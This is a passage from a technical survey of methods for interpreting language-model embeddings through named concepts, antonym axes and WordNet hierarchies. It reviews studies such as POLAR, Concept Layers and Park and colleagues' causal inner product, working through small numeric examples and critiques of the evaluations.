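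An earlier method by Berend fills the same table of weights with the NPPMI scores that Balogh and colleagues used, and it is nearly as accurate, at 65.2% for BERT and 74.2% for SenseBERT. Ficsor and Berend correlated each coordinate from one method with the coordinate of the same name from the other. The average rank correlation was only 0.35 for BERT and 0.59 for SenseBERT. So two coordinates named noun.food can predict about equally well and still order words quite differently. Much of the disagreement may concern words unrelated to food, but a reader who interprets every coordinate of a word would encounter it constantly.

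The map from vectors to concepts can also be a neural network. *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation* (Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, 2019) trained one to turn static word2vec vectors into scores for 637 concepts from the Microsoft Concept Graph, so that *chair* should activate *furniture*. On unseen words, its weighted F1 score was 0.22. It did well on *province* (0.81) and *choreographer* (0.76) but never correctly recognised a *dish*, a *meal* or a *salad*. Its concept profiles had fewer active concepts than those from cosine similarity and were easier to read. But a flexible network can compute a category that is only implicit in the vector, which makes its output harder to treat as a description of the vector.

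### Defining the coordinates as similarities

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, do without annotated words. They take the name of each concept, such as *Disease outbreaks*, and run it through the same model that produced the vector they want to explain. If f is the model and τ(c) the text for concept c, the concept vector is ĉ = f(τ(c)). A vector l then becomes

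(sim(l, ĉ₁), sim(l, ĉ₂), …, sim(l, ĉₙ)).

With cosine similarity and vectors of length 1, this is the matrix product M l, where the rows of M are the concept vectors. (Lists of opposites can supply axes too, with each axis running from one word of a pair to the other.)

The concepts come from Wikipedia's category graph, which has 37 categories on the first level below the root, 706 on the second and 3,467 on the third. Using a whole level gives either a very coarse list or a very long one, so Simhi and Markovitch search for a list that suits a given collection of texts. They start with the 37 top categories and compute the average similarity of the texts to each. They then expand the category with the highest average by adding the best of its subcategories, and repeat this until the list reaches the size they want, usually 768. For medical texts, the search would add many kinds of disease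 and leave sport as a single entry. If the texts have class labels, the search also favors expanding categories that group different classes together, because these need finer distinctions.

Most of the tests use a sentence embedding model. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top three concepts were *Viruses*, *Disease outbreaks* and *Virus taxonomy*. The top concepts can also reveal differences between models. For *FC Barcelona*, one model ranked *Government of Spain* and *Spanish people* highest, and another ranked *Team sports* and *Sports teams* highest. The original vectors support this difference. In the first model, the club was closer to "politics in Spain" than to "Miami Dolphin", and in the second it was closer to "Miami Dolphin".

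Using the method on a static embedding matrix is less straightforward. A name like *Disease outbreaks* takes several tokens, so the matrix has no row for it. One would have to combine rows, as researchers combine the output vectors of several words into one vector for a WordNet synset. Simhi and Markovitch build their vectors by averaging over tokens, and they trace the text *Government* through BERT from the input embedding upwards. At the last layer, the top three concepts were *Transport*, *Medicine* and *Corruption*, which is hard to accept as an account of how the model represents *government*. The method ranks the concepts for any vector, so it always produces a top three.

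### Do the similarities reflect the model?

Simhi and Markovitch first trained classifiers on the original vectors and on the concept similarities. Nearest-neighbour classifiers of the two kinds agreed on 75–98% of texts, depending on the dataset. Simhi and Markovitch point out that this agreement is not enough, because naming each original dimension with a random English word would give 100% agreement and readable labels without explaining anything.

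Simhi and Markovitch showed three graduate students only the top three concepts for a text and asked them to assign it to one of two classes. They compared the majority answer with the output of a classifier trained on the original vectors. For each of four datasets, they chose ten texts that the classifier got right and ten that it got wrong (seven in one dataset). A rater who always knew the true class would agree with the classifier on only 40 of the 77 texts. The students agreed with it on about 57, so the concepts must have conveyed some of the classifier's mistakes as well as the topic of the text.

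Agreement ranged from 65% to 85%, but the individual figures are uncertain because each dataset had only 20 texts. Coin flips would reach at least 65% about one time in eight. The students also had some help, because the search had fitted the list to the training texts and a selection step had cut it to the most useful fifth before anyone picked the top three.

In a second version, three embedding models replaced the students, and each chose the class whose name was most similar to the three concepts. Their choices matched the classifier's in 53–90% of cases. As a baseline, Simhi and Markovitch named each original dimension after the word or concept with the highest value on it and picked the top three in the same way. Their own method did better in all but two comparisons, but the baseline is weak because single coordinates have little meaning.

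### Why similarities do not rebuild the vector

The *wolf* example showed that when concept vectors overlap, a vector's dot products with them are not the coefficients that rebuild it. *Viruses*, *Disease outbreaks* and *Virus taxonomy* presumably overlap a good deal. Adding up the concept vectors, each weighted by its similarity to l, gives MᵀM l, which equals l for every l only if MᵀM is the identity matrix. With as many concepts as dimensions, that requires all the concept vectors to be orthogonal.

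Suppose that the space of the *wolf* example has a third dimension, so that *animal* is (1, 0, 0), *predator* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *wolf* is (3, 2, 1). The similarities of *wolf* to the two concepts (here plain dot products) are still 3 and 3.4. To get coefficients from them, we have to correct for the overlap between the concepts. When the concept vectors are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse does this:

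M† = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

MMᵀ contains the similarities between the concepts. Multiplying by its inverse turns 3 and 3.4 into the coefficients 1.5 and 2.5, and multiplying by Mᵀ adds up the concept vectors with these weights. The result is (3, 2, 0), the combination of *animal* and *predator* closest to *wolf*. The 1 in the third dimension is lost because no concept in the list has a component in that dimension.

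### A concept layer inside the model

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) builds this step into a model. Between two layers, it multiplies the hidden state by M, which gives the state's similarities to the concepts, and then by M†, which turns those similarities back into a vector for the next layer. Everything the later layers receive therefore passes through the concepts. The model was a small sentence encoder with six layers and 384 dimensions, and the concepts were 100 Wikipedia categories, so at most 100 of the 384 dimensions remain. To make up for the loss, Bidusa and Markovitch retrained the later layers until their vectors resembled those of the original model. They froze the earlier layers because the concept vectors came from those layers.

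Unlike Simhi and Markovitch's search for concepts, theirs adds a subcategory if the sample texts vary more in their similarity to it than to its parent category, since a concept that is equally similar to every text can't be used to tell the texts apart.

The table shows results for a single concept layer, placed before the last layer of the model, with a list chosen for each dataset.

| | News topics (AG News) | Positive or negative reviews (Yelp) | Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) |
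|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, accuracy | 91.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| With concept layer, new classifier | 91.9% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| With concept layer, original classifier | 90.9% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Same answer as the original model (new classifier) | 95.9% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

Accuracy barely changes, and a list of concepts chosen from general text does nearly as well, except with the original Yelp classifier, where accuracy falls to 87.7%. But these figures are weak evidence about the concepts, because M†M is a projection onto the space that the 100 concept vectors span, and any other 100 vectors spanning that space would give the same projection. The tasks are also easy enough that any 100 dimensions may suffice. Repeating the procedure with 100 random directions would show whether they do.

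The Yelp list includes *Potato museums*, *Antarctica*, *Entertainment in Chennai* and *Toy halls of fame* alongside more apt entries such as *Cuisine*, *Pubs* and *Nightlife*. It has no entry for praise, disappointment or any other attitude, yet the model still separates positive from negative reviews 90.8% of the time. Some combination of similarities must therefore encode attitude, even though the names of the concepts have nothing to do with it. Someone reading a review's top concepts would learn its topic but not the information the classifier uses to judge whether it is positive.

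The layer also lets a user intervene by multiplying one similarity by a discount factor before M† turns the list back into a vector. Bidusa and Markovitch turn down *Economy* for an imagined user who doesn't mind high prices, and show three reviews complaining about the cost that changed from negative to positive. This is only a proof of concept, as they say, because they don't report how many reviews changed, how many of those concerned prices, or what turning down an unrelated concept would have done.

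The effect of such an edit on the vector is also not obvious. Suppose we set the similarity of *wolf* to *animal* to 0 and leave its similarity to *predator* at 3.4. The pseudo-inverse M† then returns (0, 4.25, 0). The coefficient of *predator* rises from 2.5 to 5.3, and that of *animal* falls from 1.5 to −3.2. The new vector must have no similarity to *animal* but the same similarity to *predator* as before, so M† strengthens whatever *predator* does not share with *animal*. Turning down *Economy* likewise leaves the similarity to *Trade*, which is also on the Yelp list, unchanged. If *Trade* carries information about prices, that information remains in the vector.

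### Missing concepts and imposed ones

The standing objection to all these methods is that they can't find a concept that is missing from the resource, however important it is to the model. They also score every concept in the resource, whether or not the model uses it.

Attitude in the Yelp reviews is clearly one missing concept, and Simhi and Markovitch left sentiment analysis out of their tests because their list had no concepts for it. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) give an idea of how large the gap can be in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. They grouped the hidden states of seven models into 1,000 clusters per layer and compared the clusters with a broad set of human-defined concepts, including parts of speech, word endings, WordNet categories and psychological word lists. Requiring a 90% match, they matched 43.6% to 72.4% of the clusters, depending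 on the model. WordNet alone accounted for 11–21%. The higher totals come from multilingual models, where the words in many of the matching clusters share only a string of letters, so those totals don't indicate better coverage of meaning.

Only some unmatched clusters are concepts that people left out of their lists. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) sorts unmatched clusters into three groups: those that combine two known categories, such as foods and plants; those that are meaningful but absent from the lists, such as compound words; and those that nobody could interpret. A longer list would help with the second group. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and still gave their model a separate channel for unnamed ones.

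The opposite failure is harder to notice, because an imposed concept looks just like a real one in the output. The best evidence comes from image classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of concepts and predict its class from the scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. When both steps were linear, the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a set of 100 classes, because two linear steps amount to one linear classifier. With a non-linear step in between, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the same images. Matching the original model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence for a list of concepts in any linear method, and the Concept Layers results have the same problem.

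Similarity also doesn't distinguish having a property from being associated with it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept. On two datasets, the average similarity to the concept was almost identical for both groups, and images without the concept often scored higher than images with it. This problem should be at least as common for words, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For example, *nurse* may well be very similar to *hospital* even though a nurse is not a kind of hospital.

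Tapli and colleagues propose a quick check on whether a list of concepts suits the data at all. They turn an image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 if all 100 are equal. On the 100-class set, relevant concepts gave 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The difference was much smaller for photographs of birds, at 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law. The same comparison would be easy to run on token embeddings, and any list that does no better than random strings could be discarded. But the check evaluates the list as a whole, so a list can pass even if it includes concepts that the model never uses. As Madsen and colleagues note, being able to read a concept off a vector does not show that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the vector along the concept's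 direction and observing the output, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did with plural nouns.

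## Can pairs of opposites serve as the axes?

Subtracting the vector of *cruel* from that of *kind* gives an axis with a label at each end. Both words are adjectives that describe how someone treats others, and the subtraction should cancel much of what they share. The difference should then point from cruelty to kindness, and the dot product or cosine of another word's vector with it gives that word's position on the scale.

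### From rating scales to directions

The idea comes from psychology. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as *soft*–*hard* by marking one of seven spaces between the two ends. They called this method the semantic differential. Ratings on different scales tended to rise and fall together, and factor analysis reduced them to three main factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three factors appeared in dozens of cultures.

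*Semantic projection* (2018) applied such scales to word vectors and recovered people's knowledge of objects without fixing a list of features in advance. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) took 732 pairs of opposites from ConceptNet and scored words by their cosine with each axis. An axis made from one pair depends heavily on the choice of pair. The *good*–*bad* axis separated positive from negative words with an AUC of 0.92, but *happy*–*evil* reached only 0.67. *Happy* and *evil* are not really opposites, so the difference between their vectors also contains the difference between a mood and a moral judgement. Averaging each word in a pair with its ten nearest neighbours before subtracting raised the mean AUC over 100 pairs from 0.78 to 0.81.

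*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) points out that it is also a problem that opposites often have neighbouring vectors. *Hot* and *cold*, for example, both occur with *soup* and *weather*. The difference between their vectors is therefore short, and the peculiarities of the two words can account for a large part of it. Most researchers reduce this effect by averaging the differences of several pairs.

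### Rebuilding vectors from opposites

The cosines alone do not rebuild a vector. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, solve for coefficients that do. They stack the antonym differences as the rows of a matrix M and look for a list of coefficients c such that

Mᵀc = x, which gives c = (Mᵀ)†x,

where † again marks the pseudo-inverse. They used 1,468 pairs for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and 1,465 for word2vec.

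The pseudo-inverse gives the coefficients that rebuild x with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to spread the weight over all the axes. In the *wolf* example, it gives coefficients of 1.98 for *animal*, 1.70 for *predator* and 0.64 for *dangerous*, whereas the L1 penalty used only two of the three. A POLAR code is therefore not sparse, and a reader looks only at the largest few of its 1,468 coefficients.

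If the axes span the whole space, the formula becomes c = M(MᵀM)⁻¹x. Each coefficient is then the dot product of the whitened axis and the whitened word. This whitening equalises the spread of the antonym differences rather than the spread of the vocabulary.

The method breaks down when the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions. Suppose two axes in a plane are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Rebuilding (3, 2) from them takes coefficients of −197 and 200, which almost cancel. With about 300 axes in 300 dimensions, the pairs probably hardly differ in some directions, which causes the same problem. Mathew and colleagues left axis counts in this range out of their plots.

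They also tried three ways of choosing a smaller set of pairs: at random, by how much words vary along each axis, and by orthogonality. The last method repeatedly adds the axis with the lowest average dot product with those already chosen. As printed, the formula doesn't take absolute values, so it would rank an axis pointing opposite to an existing one above one at right angles to it. The choice of method mattered only for small sets. On most tasks, 400 axes came close to the original vectors' accuracy, and several tasks needed fewer.

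With all the pairs, the accuracies were:

| Task | word2vec, original | word2vec, POLAR | GloVe, original | GloVe, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey news | 94.7% | 92.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Christian or atheist posts | 81.2% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Question types | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 81.6% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| Analogies | 74.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 72.7% |

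Mathew and colleagues conclude that the axes add interpretability with little loss in performance. But the first four rows give almost no evidence about the axes, because random vectors that span the same space should do about as well, as with Concept Layers.

Tests of analogies and word similarity are more informative because they use cosines between codes, and the whitening changes those cosines. The codes' agreement with human similarity ratings rose on seven of nine lists for GloVe and fell on eight of nine for word2vec. The whitening could explain the gains for GloVe even if opposites are not meaningful axes.

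To test the labels directly, Mathew and colleagues showed three annotators ten axes for each of 100 words: the five with the largest POLAR coefficients and five chosen at random from the lower half of the ranking. The annotators picked the five that best described the word. Their most popular choice was among POLAR's five 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their two most popular choices were both among POLAR's five 67% of the time (22% by chance), but all five choices matched only 9% of the time. The axes with the largest coefficients clearly describe a word better than those from the lower half, but the test doesn't show that they are the best of the 1,468.

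Some of the top axes for a word are obviously unrelated to it, such as *foolish*–*intelligent* and *curve*–*square* for *unlock*. Some pairs aren't opposites, such as *ear*–*eye* and *fix*–*science*, both in the top five for *phone*.

### Opposite senses

*Right* is the opposite of both *left* and *wrong*, but a static embedding gives it a single vector for both meanings. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses WordNet senses as the ends of each axis, and contextual vectors from BERT. WordNet has over 6,000 pairs of opposite senses, of which 1,763 have example sentences for both senses. *SensePOLAR* runs the examples through BERT, averages the word's vectors for each sense, subtracts one average from the other, and applies POLAR's change of basis.

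For *right* in "he went to the right", the *left*–*right* axis ranked first and the *wrong*–*right* axis ranked 44th. In "his argument is right", the *wrong*–*right* axis ranked first and the *left*–*right* axis ranked 38th. The legal sense in "film rights" was less clear, as its axis ranked ninth.

When Engler and colleagues inserted the codes into fine-tuned BERT models and retrained the last layers, the F1 score on the question-answering test SQuAD 1.1 fell from 93.15 to 93.12. Scores fell most on tasks with little training data, for example from 63.2% to 59.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. As with POLAR, there are more axes than embedding dimensions (768 here), so high scores are expected whatever the axes mean.

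The annotators' favorite axis was again among the top five 88% of the time. In another test, people saw a word's top ten axes and chose which of two senses it had. They were right about 95% of the time, but the examples were hand-picked. Engler and colleagues also report less convincing results. For example, *doctor* scored far towards *guilty* on the *innocent*–*guilty* axis. They suspect this is because guilty doctors get written about more, which would make it another case where an axis reflects a word's associations instead of a property of the thing it names.

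SensePOLAR can't separate a token's senses in an embedding matrix, which has only one row per token. Finding enough axes would also be harder. A current language model's token embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and rebuilding them would take at least as many pairs of opposites, preferably made of single-token words.

### Do the axes agree with people?

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, compared antonym axes with human ratings, such as the danger of animals and the cost of clothes. With GloVe vectors, the axes ordered pairs of items correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance and 58% for sorting the words by frequency. The axes' accuracy ranged from 87% for the gender of first names to 46% for the speed of sports.

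Fitting each axis to human ratings as well as to the opposites raised the average to 80%. An axis fitted to ratings alone reached only 54% on new words. Most categories had about 50 items, so some direction in 300 dimensions always fits their ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki found perfect fits even after scrambling the ratings. A good fit on the rated words is therefore no evidence that the embeddings contain the property. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) reports further gains from fitting the order of the ratings instead of their exact values.

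How well word embeddings agree with surveys also depends on the subject. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared the two on 17 dimensions of how people see one another. They found a close match on average, but a much better one for gender than for race.

### Twenty-eight scales in the embedding matrix

Kozlowski and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of such axes in language models' vocabularies. They used the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, where the relationships were somewhat weaker. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. After dropping words that were not single tokens and scales that were redundant or too hard to measure, they kept 301 words and 28 scales.

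For each scale they chose ten pairs of opposites, scaled each pair's difference to length 1, and averaged the ten to get an axis. A word's score is its cosine similarity with that axis. The correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across scales. They didn't use the ratings to build the axes, so the overfitting that Erk and Apidianaki describe can't explain the correlation.

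Output (unembedding) vectors give similar results. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) uses axes for valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal and dominance to control a robot's face. Each axis is the average output vector of the 50 words that people rate highest on that quality, minus the average for the 50 they rate lowest. On 300 other words, rank correlations between the axes and human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 across six models. The test was fairly easy because each axis was scored on words for which its quality was the most salient of the three.

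Kozlowski and colleagues then measured how much the 28 scales overlap. In a principal component analysis of the words' scores, the first three components accounted for 40–55% of the variance. If the scales were uncorrelated, three of them would account for 11%. The first component was evaluation, as in Osgood's work. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with *blank*–*colorful* and *bland*–*savory* as its main scales, and the third roughly matched activity.

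Uncorrelated scales are an easy baseline to beat, because even axes made from random word pairs will give correlated scores if the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Many pairs of axes had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, while random directions in more than a thousand dimensions typically have cosines of 0.03 or less. The stronger evidence is that these overlaps follow the human pattern. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between the same scales in the survey, a match that unequal variance alone would not produce.

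### Moving a token along a scale

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether these overlaps affect the model's output in the experiment where moving *winter* towards *beautiful* also made it *kinder*. They asked the model whether it associated a word more with, say, *kind* or *cruel*, and measured the probabilities of the two answers. They then scaled one of the 28 axes to 0.35 times the length of the word's token embedding, added it to the embedding, rescaled the result to the embedding's original length and asked again. They averaged the results over ten pairs of opposites per scale and both orders of the two answers.

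Part of the result follows from geometry. For axes f and g of length 1, adding 0.35f to an embedding of length 1 changes its dot product with g by 0.35 times the cosine of f and g, before the rescaling. At a cosine of 0.3, the shift is about 0.1. The experiment also shows that the models' answers follow these shifts. Side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine in all three Gemma models, and reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest one. The nearly orthogonal pairs serve as a control, since moving a token the same distance along one axis had little effect on the other's scale.

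### What orthogonal axes would measure

A change on one of the 28 axes usually brings changes on others, so a reader can't treat them as separate qualities, even if they are linearly independent. They also span at most 28 of the model's dimensions, so most of what distinguishes *nitrogen* from *oxygen* probably lies outside them.

Making the axes orthogonal would stop the side effects but change what the axes measure. Suppose *kind*–*cruel* and *soft*–*hard* have a cosine of 0.3, and a word's vector points exactly in the soft direction. Its scores are 1 for softness and 0.3 for kindness. If we keep the kindness axis and remove its component from the softness axis, the scores become 0.95 and 0.3. If we keep the softness axis instead, the scores become 1 and 0. The word's kindness score therefore depends on which axis we treat first.

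A human rating corresponds more naturally to a dot product than to a coefficient, because someone who rates a word for kindness doesn't first subtract whatever softness would predict. *Augmenting Weak Semantic Cognitive Maps with an “Abstractness” Dimension* makes a related observation about a map of word meanings whose first three principal components resemble valence, arousal and dominance. The resemblance can only be approximate, because principal components are uncorrelated and people's ratings of the three qualities are strongly correlated.

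Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, as the causal inner product does, before building the axes. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlaps between axes carry meaning and that whitening removes it. That is plausible, but whitening also magnifies the directions in which the vocabulary varies least, and these may be mostly noise, which could also explain the drop. Making only the 28 axes orthogonal, without changing the rest of the space, would help separate the two explanations.

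A model's user may still want to make *winter* more beautiful without making it kinder. If the axes are linearly independent, some direction changes the beauty scale and leaves the other 27 unchanged. But that direction contains only the part of beauty that no other scale shares, so it would leave out much of the general goodness people mean by "beautiful".

### The same scales in hidden states

Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the study on the network's hidden states in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, using layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Because a word no longer had to be a single token, they could use all 360 words in the survey.

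| | Token embeddings (2025) | Hidden states (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Llama 3, 3B and 70B |
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores in three components | 40–55% | over 70% |

Both studies found that the axes overlap and that the overlaps resemble those in human ratings. The hidden states fit the ratings somewhat better and concentrate more of the variance in three components. This could mean that the layers strengthen structure already present in the embeddings, but the studies used different models, words and scales. Comparing the embedding matrix and the middle layers of one model, with the same words, would show whether they do.

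Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the axes themselves, without projecting any words onto them, so a lopsided set of words could not make the scales look correlated. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger, compared with 9% for 32 orthogonal axes of equal length. The first component matched its human counterpart individually, but the second and third matched only after a rotation chosen to maximise agreement between the two sets of components.

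Steering the hidden states had side effects in proportion to the cosine here too. The side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, by roughly a factor of ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the weaker side effects to the larger model's resistance to steering in general, rather than to its keeping the qualities further apart.

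## How are WordNet concepts represented in a language model's output vectors?

Unlike *kind*, *animal* has no opposite, so no pair of words gives an axis for it. Instead, one can collect every word below *animal* in WordNet's hierarchy and look for a vector that separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of such vectors and estimated more than 900 of them from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. (The first author is Kiho Park, not the Park who rotated word vectors with parsimax.) In this theory, the vector for *mammal* is the vector for *animal* plus a second vector at right angles to the *animal* vector.

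### An inner product chosen by meaning

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product, and training does not determine which inner product to use. An invertible matrix can change the angles between the unembedding vectors γ(y) without changing any logit, as long as the final hidden states change to match. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose an inner product based on what the concepts mean in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023).

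A concept here is something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and it is defined by pairs of words that differ only in that respect. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, male/female and English/French are causally separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both at once. A causal inner product is any inner product under which the vectors for causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

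Finding one directly would require vectors for a very large number of concepts, so Park, Choe and Veitch make a statistical assumption instead. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary in this way, the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix gives a causal inner product:

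⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, with *king* at (0, 0), *queen* at (1, 0), *roi* at (0.6, 0.8) and *reine* at (1.6, 0.8). The step from *king* to *queen* is (1, 0) and the step from *king* to *roi* is (0.6, 0.8), so their ordinary dot product is 0.6. The covariance matrix has the rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has the rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −3), whose dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The result is zero because male and female words are equally common in both languages. Without *reine*, sex and language would be correlated and the result would not be zero.

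We get the same inner product by whitening the vectors first and then using the ordinary dot product:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

The hidden states need a matching transformation so that the model's predictions stay the same. A concept also has a direction among the hidden states, such as the direction from the hidden state for "He is the" to the one for "She is the". Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, with enough separable concepts, a causal inner product makes this direction the same as the one from the output vector for *king* to the one for *queen*. The same vector can then be used to measure a concept in a token and to add that concept to a hidden state.

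The covariance formula is only one of many causal inner products. Orthogonality leaves one number per dimension free, and the formula sets all of these numbers to 1 for lack of a principle for choosing them. The choice affects the length of each concept's vector.

### How a concept gets a length

Adding the vector for *animal* to a hidden state should make an animal word more likely without changing any other concept. Park and colleagues extend this requirement to concepts below *animal* in the hierarchy, so the vector must not favor mammals over birds or dogs over cats. If it did, it would represent a mixture of *animal* and a narrower concept.

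Adding a vector v to a hidden state changes the logit of each token y by v · g(y). The probability of *dog* relative to *cat* stays the same only if v · g(dog) = v · g(cat). The same is true of any two animal tokens, so all animal tokens have the same dot product with v. All the other tokens also share one value, which must be lower. Since adding a constant vector to all the token vectors doesn't change any predictions, we can choose the origin so that this lower value is zero. In practice, Park and colleagues use the average token vector as the origin, because most tokens lack any given concept.

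If v has length 1, every animal token has the same dot product b with it, and every other token has a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then scale v to length b. The scaled vector, v_animal, is the component of every animal token along the *animal* direction, so each animal token is v_animal plus a remainder orthogonal to it. Each animal token's dot product with v_animal is therefore b², the squared length of v_animal.

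Here is a made-up example that satisfies these conditions exactly, with v_animal = (1, 1, 0), v_mammal = (2, 0, 0) and v_bird = (0, 2, 0):

| Token | Vector | Dot product with *animal* | Dot product with *mammal* | Dot product with *bird* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| *cat* | (2, 0, −1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| *eagle* | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| *stone* | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

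The theory doesn't allow degrees of membership, so an oyster must count as an animal exactly as much as a dog does. Park and colleagues don't expect trained vectors to match this exactly, but they expect the animal tokens' dot products with the animal vector to be close to one value and other tokens' to be close to zero.

### Why the refinement is orthogonal

In the example, v_mammal − v_animal is (1, −1, 0), and its dot product with v_animal is zero. Park and colleagues prove that this orthogonality holds for any concept and a narrower one below it. Adding v_mammal − v_animal changes the share of mammals among animals. Under the causal inner product, any vector that leaves this share unchanged must be orthogonal to v_mammal − v_animal. Adding v_animal must not change the share, so the two vectors are orthogonal.

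The vector for *mammal* is therefore the sum of two orthogonal parts, v_animal and the refinement v_mammal − v_animal. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up:

‖v_mammal‖² = ‖v_animal‖² + ‖v_mammal − v_animal‖².

In the example, this is 4 = 2 + 2. The same holds one level up, where *animal* is *organism* plus a refinement. Substituting that into the formula gives

‖v_mammal‖² = ‖v_organism‖² + ‖v_animal − v_organism‖² + ‖v_mammal − v_animal‖².

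The refinements at different levels are also orthogonal to each other, so each step down the hierarchy adds a new direction and makes the vector longer.

Independent component analysis could not give *animal* and *mammal* separate axes because the two are correlated. The refinement, which represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals, avoids this problem because it doesn't overlap with *animal*. Park and colleagues suggest that methods such as sparse autoencoders should look for refinements, because the full vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* overlap and may be hard to separate.

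The theorem does not determine the angle between two refinements at the same level, so the shared *animal* component does not guarantee the substantial cosine between *mammal* and *bird* that Park and colleagues expect from it. In the example, the refinements for *mammal* and *bird* are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their inner product cancels the contribution from *animal*, so v_mammal and v_bird are orthogonal. The first two coordinates of *dog* are then *animal* plus the *mammal* refinement, or equally *animal* minus the *bird* refinement. A dictionary containing every refinement would again need a rule for choosing among codes.

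### Categories as simplices

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} has one vector per member, and Park and colleagues represent the category by the shape with these vectors as its corners. If the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the members, this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line instead, moving along it could not make *fish* more likely without also changing the probability of *mammal* relative to *bird*. With a triangle, we can move towards *fish* at right angles to the side joining *mammal* and *bird*, which keeps their relative probability the same.

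The triangle is orthogonal to v_animal because moving from one corner to another changes the kind of animal but not whether it is an animal. Three or four vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form a simplex, so a simplex alone is weak evidence.

### Estimating the vectors from WordNet

Park and colleagues used the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets in WordNet with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Each synset's word list includes the words of all synsets below it, so *dog* counts towards both *mammal* and *animal*. They also added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to these lists.

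An obvious estimate of a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. But the dot products with that average vary considerably from word to word, while the theory requires them to be equal. So Park and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words are far from the rest of the vocabulary and close to one another. If m is the average of the words' whitened vectors and C is their covariance matrix, the method takes

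d = C†m, rescaled to length 1, and v = (d · m) d.

Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse C† gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ more. For example, if m = (2, 2) and the words have variance 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second, then C†m = (20, 2), which points almost entirely along the first axis. A synset with 50 words is far too small to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so they stabilised C with a standard shrinkage method.

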